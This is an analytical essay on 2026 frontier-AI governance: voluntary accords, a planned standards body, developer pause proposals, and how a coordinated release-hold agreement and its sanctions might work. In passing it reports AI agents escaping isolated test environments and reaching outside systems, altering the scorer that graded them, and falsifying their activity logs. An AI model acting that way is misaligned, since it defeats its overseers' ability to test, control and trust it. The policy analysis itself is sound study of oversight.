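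On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord is one page long and has four layers of "controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team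 checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The promise about hacking followed a summer of security incidents. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, OpenAI's models had escaped from isolated test environments and reached external systems, and Anthropic had reported several cases of its models reaching other organisations' systems during testing.

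A company can meet all four requirements and still release a model that its auditor considers dangerous. The signatories promised to have their controls assessed, but they named no test that a model must pass and gave the auditor no power to delay a release. According to Business Standard, the accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Each company therefore hires its own auditor. One of Symantec's partners used a similar freedom to narrow its audit.

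Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim to have" the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

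These dates will make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, since anyone can ask on 1 January who its auditor is. But the deadline for hiring auditors oddly falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so auditors may at first have to assess the controls without an agreed minimum. The directors may also meet before the standards are in use.

Nvidia made the same promises about its own models as the other signatories did. It did not agree to refuse chips to a developer that broke the accord. Such a promise could have made its signature matter more than the others, because Nvidia makes much of the hardware that frontier developers need.

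### The Paris call

In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The governments were those of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to BetaKit. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere.

The signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models, and to develop and follow common technical standards. They also agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warning of problems, and to shut down their systems when something goes wrong, so that a failure does not spread.

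The shutdown promise goes further than anything in the White House Accord, because it concerns whether a model stays in use. Its value depends on who decides that something has gone wrong. If the developer decides, it will have to weigh a possible danger to other people against the income it would lose. The developer also can't shut down copies of a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already on other people's computers. Mistral, for example, has published the weights of many of its models.

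Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call. BetaKit reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have joined both the Paris call and the White House Accord, so they have promised more than their direct competitors Google and Meta.

### A planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he thought funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would have to hire experts and pay for large-scale testing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working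 on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight of their new AI safety group. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the companies went ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, based on unnamed sources, reported that they hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No confirmed report of a launch had appeared by early December.

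The founders' tentative name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives three proposed functions:

- to set standards for testing models before release
- to set standards for reporting safety incidents
- to certify outside auditors

Certifying auditors may be the most useful function in the short term, because the signatories of the White House Accord can currently choose any auditor. An auditor that needed the Authority's approval to work for any of the large developers would have a reason not to be lenient with one of them. The Authority would still not decide which models can be released.

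The founders have not set out any enforcement powers. Unlike brokers, developers would have no statutory duty to belong, so one that failed a test could resign and release its model the next day. It would lose only the benefits of membership, which will be small unless customers, insurers or cloud companies require membership.

It is also unclear who could join, and on what terms. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails, and that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". If the three founders write the tests before anyone else joins, smaller companies will have to meet standards designed around the founders' models and budgets. Letting in every developer would address Gomez's objection, but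 it would also give more companies a say over rules that might delay their products.

Meta is the most important company known to have resisted the plan. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord and called it "a significant positive step". These positions are compatible because Meta hires its own auditor under the accord, while a standards body could have given its competitors influence over how outsiders test its models. But Zuckerberg's reasons are not public, and the report of his advice is second-hand. If Meta did not join, a large company with the money to train frontier models would be outside the Authority from the start.

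### What the developers propose

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan on 12 September, in the essay where he asked for an antitrust waiver. He summarises the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would then jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would also seek an understanding with China on safety, while keeping its chip export controls.

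Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI made the same commitment. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, praises both companies for this but argues that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, because the developers want to protect their intellectual property. INPO had similar trouble getting access to Philadelphia Electric's internal investigation.

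In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks Congress for a law. Its main elements would be:

- risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before a release
- compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties
- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer
- a waiting period before a new model can help to build its successors
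- a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds and its safeguards have not kept up

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days, which would let people study the new model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic's own trial period is only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

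The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much longer Amodei thinks a company could wait if its rivals had to do the same. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, he writes, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead. He also argues that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of a voluntary commitment, and that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

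On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed in a memo shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing the next threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

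Anthropic and OpenAI both want the permitted level of capability to depend on the state of the safeguards, but they disagree somewhat about the danger. Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely with enough care and time, and calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman and Brockman's argument implies that a model could be too capable even if its developers had made no mistakes, which would justify an upper limit as well as a delay. Such a limit would be hard to write because a model may far exceed people at mathematics but fall short of them at managing a long project. A single threshold for intelligence relative to humans would therefore depend heavily on the choice of tests.

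Critics have attacked these plans from opposite sides. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators more easily than small ones. He is right about the costs, although a law could exempt small models. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks a slower pace is not enough and has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that the risk assessments would restrain a company determined to game them. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy a California law and another to govern its own decisions.

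In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. A leader would benefit from a rule that held every company in its present position. But Amodei now asks for tests by outsiders and a legal power to block his own company's models, which seems an unlikely way to protect its lead. He has also come close to agreeing with Karpf on self-regulation, writing in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

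### Pauses announced one at a time

With no law yet in place for these proposals, several developers held back work on their own. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused more training and testing after further incidents. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Zuckerberg also said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

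Anthropic announced in the November essay that it had moved pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January for its next frontier model, a delay of at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. InfoCom reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to this kind of work and that more than 100 others were due to follow.

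Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post. The Axios article confirms that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule but does not mention misuse.

These companies each gave their own reasons, and none said it was pausing in return for a rival's promise. They also did not stop at the same time. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. A developer that delays alone avoids the antitrust risk of a joint pause but gives its competitors time to catch up. Anthropic accepted that disadvantage for six weeks. Nobody outside the company can hold it to a longer delay, or find out whether it would have waited at all if Google had been further ahead.

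The existing arrangements and the planned Authority compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who is in it | What it requires before a release | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Nothing, though members may share information about risks | The Forum, when a company applies | No published penalty |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies, including most large developers | Severe risks kept below thresholds that each company sets | Mainly the company itself | Public criticism |
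| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Controls on models, but no test that a model must pass | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Paris call | Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Disclosure of risks and some independent testing | Independent testers, in part | Not yet clear |
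| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Testing to a common standard | Probably auditors that the Authority certifies | Not yet decided |

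## How a closed agreement on model release would work

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

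Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published an early design, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how it would work. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. The other developers are notified and pause their own similar models. Researchers then study the dangerous ability and add safeguards, and work resumes only once it meets certain safety thresholds.

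One company's bad result therefore stops everyone. A developer that finds a danger doesn't fall behind rivals that never looked for it, which removes one of the main reasons to hide bad results. But a leading developer can lose months because a weaker rival's model failed, and developers that want to keep working all have a reason to test less rigorously.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause. The last column gives Felstead's view of the risk under US antitrust law.

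| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers, with tests by a third party | Considerable, because a court could treat it as a joint cut in output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Still present, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
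| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None |

A closed release agreement would either be a pausing agreement or use a mutual auditor. The auditor version looks less like a cartel because the developers sign no contract with one another. But each developer still promises to stop when the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed, and a court may care more about that promise than about who signed the contracts.

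### The trigger

The agreement has to specify which result starts a hold. This could be a capability result, such as the model carrying out a serious cyberattack by itself, or a safety result, such as testers getting past the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping an attacker. Using a safety result restricts developers less, since they can release a powerful model once they have protected it well. It is also easier to dispute, because safeguards that resist one team for a week may fail against another.

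OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Felstead points out that the Charter doesn't define such a project or say what counts as close, so it would be very hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

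Precise triggers also have problems. A developer can train a model to pass a known test, and the Council on Foreign Relations article on a proposed AI regulator warns that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models may also interfere with their tests. In OpenAI's 2026 security evaluations, agents altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their activity logs, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who should be able to stop an AI developer.

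A test also comes late, because the developer has to build the model first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty between states, argues that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so developers need to stop before they train a system that could have them. A limit on the computing power used in training would apply before the model is built, but it would go out of date as training methods improved. The proposal estimates that the size of chip cluster worth monitoring would have to fall by a factor of three each year.

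Developers can also get round a limit on training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that a model can make up for less training by doing more computation when it answers, for instance by producing many answers and choosing among them. In his illustration, this cuts the training needed for a given ability by a factor of 100. He concludes that training thresholds are useful for picking out models that need a closer look, and this seems the best use for them in a release agreement too. Members could run the full test on models trained with computing power above the threshold, then use the results to decide which ones to hold.

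### Notice to the other members

A member whose model fails has to tell the others enough for them to check their own models. A detailed description of the failure may give away a method of attack or show how far ahead the member is, and a rival that learns of a breakthrough might speed up its own work. The members could send their reports to an intermediary, which would pass on only the type of danger and the test that revealed it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, favours an intermediary for safety information because direct exchanges between competitors can break antitrust law.

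It is hard to say when the duty to report should begin. Engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A rule that members must report a danger within 48 hours of recognising it would have let OpenAI wait two months. Members should therefore have to report signs they can't explain, even though many will turn out to be harmless.

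### Outside verification

Competitors have little reason to trust a test that a company runs on its own model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own evaluations on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. A release agreement needs outsiders to see a model before its release. Under Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies currently decide for each release whether to give outsiders access, and those outsiders work under a non-disclosure agreement.

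Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team inside each developer, paid from a pooled fund so that no company pays the people who check it. Concerns would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone on the team who did not report to the chief executive would have the power to stop certain actions. The paper is candid about how a company could undermine this, for example by writing the list of actions so narrowly that it never applies. (Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea.)

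The team also needs enough time. If a proper review takes 60 days and the agreement allows 30, the reviewers must either approve a model they don't understand or hold up one that may be safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. If the checks kept taking longer while models came out faster, the public would know that the reviewers were falling behind, though neither number would show that a model was safe.

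A testing body that sees every developer's unreleased models would become a prime target for spies. Several smaller bodies would each see fewer models, and some proposals include them for other reasons. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), governments license private regulators that compete to oversee companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market and lets its regulators impose fines, require audits and revoke licences. A United Nations scientific panel included the idea among its options in September 2026.

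Competition should make the regulators quicker and more skilled, but a company may choose the most lenient one. As a safeguard, a government can withdraw a bad regulator's licence. *Regulatory Markets* concedes that officials would need the expertise to judge results, and that the threat of losing a licence would have to be realistic. Results are especially hard to judge when disasters are rare, because a regulator that approves everything will have a perfect record until the first one. *Both eyes open* also raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the regulators. An agreement could assign regulators to models at random to reduce the risk of companies choosing lenient ones.

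### What the hold covers

Developers release models in stages, so an agreement to hold a release would need a limit for each stage, such as a maximum number of users and a list of permitted purposes. A company may give a model to a few outside testers, then to selected customers, then to paying subscribers and software companies. If the hold applies to the testers, it prevents the work most likely to find a problem. If it applies only to the general public, a developer can sell the model to its 100 largest customers and truthfully claim that it hasn't been released.

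A release agreement also needs to define what counts as a model. Ball points out that developers change their models' weights almost weekly. A company could avoid a hold on a new model by adding the same ability to one already on sale. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, so that the rules covered everything the company built. A release agreement could similarly require members to retest a product whenever an update gave it a listed ability.

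The largest gap in an agreement on release is that it would not cover use inside the company. A model that is too dangerous to sell can still write the company's code and help design the next model. A hold on release might therefore leave the leading developer's advantage intact, out of public view. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor stop a developer from releasing a model above a set level of ability, and also from starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside an isolated environment.

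Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models suggests what a limit on internal use might look like. Outsiders would find it hard to check, because it exempts safety work and researchers can describe a lot of work as safety research. Anthropic also kept smaller-scale research going when it delayed its next large training run, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It could do so because it had set its own terms, but rivals in a joint hold would want to know exactly what each of them could continue. The law offers little to copy. Ansari cites research showing that the EU's AI Act covers models used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions, but says that the practical duties are still undeveloped.

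### Lifting the hold

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states might relax a treaty that capped the computing power used in training. None of the weapons and environmental treaties it surveys set particular criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly dealt with what happens when one state wants to leave. Companies under a hold on release would want much clearer terms for ending it, because they would lose sales every week it lasted.

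The main choice is between a condition for lifting the limits that is easy to check and one that depends on how dangerous the model is. Anyone can check whether 90 days have passed, but a developer can spend those days preparing its launch instead of fixing the model. A council of experts could judge whether the model has become safe enough, but members may not accept its judgment. Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits last for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. Companies could do this on a smaller scale by agreeing on a 60-day hold that ends with a test the developer has not seen.

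The members should not vote on whether to let a model back on the market. Each of them sells competing models, so a vote would give the developer's rivals a say in when it could return. The steel-tubing company that recruited voters to keep plastic tubing out of the US electrical code also stood to gain from excluding a competing product. A supermajority rule would be worse, since a minority of competitors could keep the model off the market indefinitely.

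An independent tester would decide more fairly, but may be too timid to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had raised concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its broad powers but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The paper proposes that the supervisor record its decisions not to act as well as those to stop something. Developers would also get a fast appeal, and emergency stops would expire quickly unless the independent body extended them.

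The members also need to settle what happens if the tester misses its deadline. If the model then goes on sale automatically, a developer gains by answering the tester's questions slowly. Pausing the clock whenever the developer owes an answer would remove most of this problem. If the hold continues instead, an understaffed tester can keep a safe model off the market, which the members could address by paying for enough staff.

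### The sanction, in numbers

A developer has a financial reason to comply with a release agreement only if the expected fine for a breach exceeds the gain. In an invented example, a developer can gain $500 million (G) by releasing a held model early. There is a 60 percent chance (p) that the other members will detect and prove the breach, and the contract sets a fine of $100 million (S). The expected fine is 0.6 × $100 million, or $60 million, so the developer releases the model. It would do so even if detection and proof were certain, because the full fine is a fifth of the gain.

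Suppose that cloud companies also refuse to serve a developer that breaks the agreement, and the developer loses $1 billion in business (V) as a result. The expected loss becomes 0.6 × ($100 million + $1 billion), or $660 million. This is more than the $500 million gain, so the developer waits. The break-even chance of detection is $500 million divided by $1.1 billion, or about 45 percent.

The figure is only 60 percent, even though everybody can see a public launch, because the members also have to prove that the company should have been holding the model. The company may say that it had fixed the fault or that this was a different version. Use inside the company is harder to detect. If a developer could gain $300 million by using the held model to build its successor, and the chance of detection were 20 percent, the expected loss would be only $220 million. Even with the cloud companies'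 help, the rule would fail unless the chance of detection reached about 27 percent.

A larger fine could in theory replace the lost access. With a 60 percent chance of detection, it would have to be about $833 million. A court might consider a fine that large a penalty and refuse to enforce it, and a developer about to release a very valuable model might pay it anyway. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by going public in November 2026, according to UA.News, and a $100 million fine would be about 0.12 percent of that.

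The gain from early release may also be smaller than developers think. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) mentions that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of its waiting period and training delay. The shares had dipped the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

### Leaving the agreement

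A developer may try to escape the agreement when it is most needed. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to a country where the contract doesn't apply. The agreement should therefore prevent members from escaping a hold that has already begun. A member's promises about a model could continue until the hold ended, even if the member resigned.

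Finke suggests that states give four months' notice before leaving a treaty. He based this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, reasoning that members should have time to respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly starts to catch up. For companies that already have their data centres, the notice period should depend on the length of a hold. If a hold could last 90 days and a member could leave with 30 days' notice, the member could give notice when the hold began and avoid the last 60 days.

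Some treaties let a state withdraw if it explains what extraordinary events made this necessary. Companies would probably ask for a similar clause in case an outsider released an equally dangerous model. Letting them out then would be reasonable, because the hold would no longer keep the ability from the public. But if a member could decide for itself that an outsider had caught up, the clause would work like the exceptions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies, so the independent tester should compare the models instead.

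Joining raises a similar problem, because the first company to sign would be the only one bound. Rosenbacke and colleagues would delay the binding parts until a set number of companies had signed. This protects the early signatories, but it gives the last company needed to reach that number leverage to demand weaker terms.

### Who could refuse a developer

The agreement in the example works only because someone else refuses to serve the developer. Ansari describes proposals that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do, keep records, and enforce rules. A cloud company can easily identify a training run because it is a long job for a known customer. Identifying a model after release is harder, because the model answers huge numbers of small, automated requests and the developer could lie about which model is answering them.

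Cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three build models of their own. If Google cut off Anthropic, it could gain customers for its Gemini models, but its investment would lose value. Google might therefore be too harsh or too lenient, and outsiders would struggle to tell why it had acted. A cloud company that cut off a developer would also lose income from renting it computing power. Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate from The Information cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Browser makers, by contrast, could reject Symantec's certificates partly because they didn't depend on certificates for income.

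Because of these conflicts, the cloud companies may not always cut off a proven offender. If they do so only half the time, the expected loss in the example falls to 0.6 × ($100 million + $500 million), or $360 million, and releasing early becomes profitable again. They would have to cut off offenders about 73 percent of the time to deter early release. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also run their models in their own large data centres, so a refusal by cloud companies would mainly threaten developers that rent theirs.

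Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to those companies, apart from Google, which designs many of its own. But the chips a developer had already installed would keep working, so a refusal would hurt its future models without stopping the early release. Nvidia would also lose a major customer. Nvidia has invested in some of these customers and builds models too. Some researchers have proposed systems that let the parties to an agreement shut down one another's AI hardware by withholding the keys to it. Finke hopes that states will build such systems but assumes in his analysis that they won't have done so.

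Insurers have a better motive, since they lose money when a model causes damage that they cover. But a wealthy AI developer, unlike a nuclear operator, can go uninsured unless the law or its customers require cover, and insurers have few past losses to base prices on. Ball's plan would instead protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models if they accepted oversight by a government-authorised private body. A developer that lost its certificate would lose that protection, which would be worth a lot only if courts often made developers pay for misuse.

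Large customers could refuse to buy a model that had not passed the test. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect hospitals and banks to prefer developers that can show who checked a model, because they have to defend their own decisions to regulators and patients. This is plausible for a hospital, but a software company that wants the best programming model has much less reason to care who checked it, and might pay extra to get it early. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that if buyers don't ask for oversight, the first developer to accept it will pay for it and get nothing in return.

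Only a government could block releases by every company in its territory, including those with their own data centres. Under Hassabis's plan, testing would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the United States. But governments also want the most capable models for their armed forces and intelligence services, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China, so officials might exempt the models that worried testers most. Without a government, though, a private agreement would probably rely on cloud companies and cautious customers, and its penalties would affect some members more than others.

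### Published weights and companies outside the agreement

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, and there is no longer a single company for a supervisor to inspect. Ansari adds that other people can retrain a published model to remove its built-in safeguards, although a platform that hosts it can still apply controls from outside. A fine might deter the next developer but could not undo the release. The agreement should therefore set a lower danger limit for publishing weights than for releasing a model that stays on the developer's computers, and require longer testing before publication.

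Developers outside the agreement can publish weights whenever they like. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the gap between American and Chinese models roughly indicates how long a hold could keep an ability from becoming widely available. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, using an estimate published in 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei says it is rarely more than six to 12 months. These figures compare countries, so open models could lag behind closed ones by more or less than this.

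If open models trailed by seven months, a 90-day hold would leave about four months before an outsider was likely to publish something comparable. Software companies could use the whole seven months to fix the weaknesses a model had found, and a DNA supplier could improve its screening. An indefinite hold would gain little more time unless it also slowed the outsiders. It might slow them somewhat, because trailing developers can learn from the leaders' released models. Over a longer period, even cooperation among the leading companies would not be enough. The 2025 treaty proposal warns that if training methods keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be able to run dangerous systems.

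An agreement among the leading developers provides a limited delay. That delay could be very valuable if a danger has a known remedy, such as software flaws that companies can fix in a few weeks, but it would help less if no remedy is in sight.

### Whether the agreement would protect incumbents

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan would also apply to a release agreement. Sacks calls a testing body modelled on FINRA a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in line to be tested and that China would win. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, fears that the biggest developers would write the rules and then shut out newcomers.

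The usual reply is that a hold applies only to the most capable models. A start-up that builds a customer-service tool would never reach the threshold, while the leading companies would reach it first and lose the most sales. This is a good answer for current start-ups, but a weaker one for a company that hopes to catch up with the leaders, because by the time it reaches the threshold they will have years of experience with the tests and much more revenue to pay for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose lighter rules for less capable models and shared supervisors for smaller companies, but concede that these would only narrow the gap.

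It would also help if someone other than the members set the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry fund the work of defining what counts as safe and tested. Sacks objects to queues partly because of staffing, and members could agree to pay for enough testers to meet the 30-day limit. The rules should also be a minimum, so that a member could always wait longer than the agreement required. thezvi notes that Amodei describes his own proposals for a law as a minimum.

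If cloud companies refused to serve any developer outside the agreement, the sanction would be much stronger, but a new competitor would need its rivals' permission to do business. The cloud companies could instead refuse only models that had failed or skipped the test, whoever built them, and let any developer take the test at an affordable price. Members would still face a real loss if they released a model early, and an outsider with a safe model could reach the market without joining.
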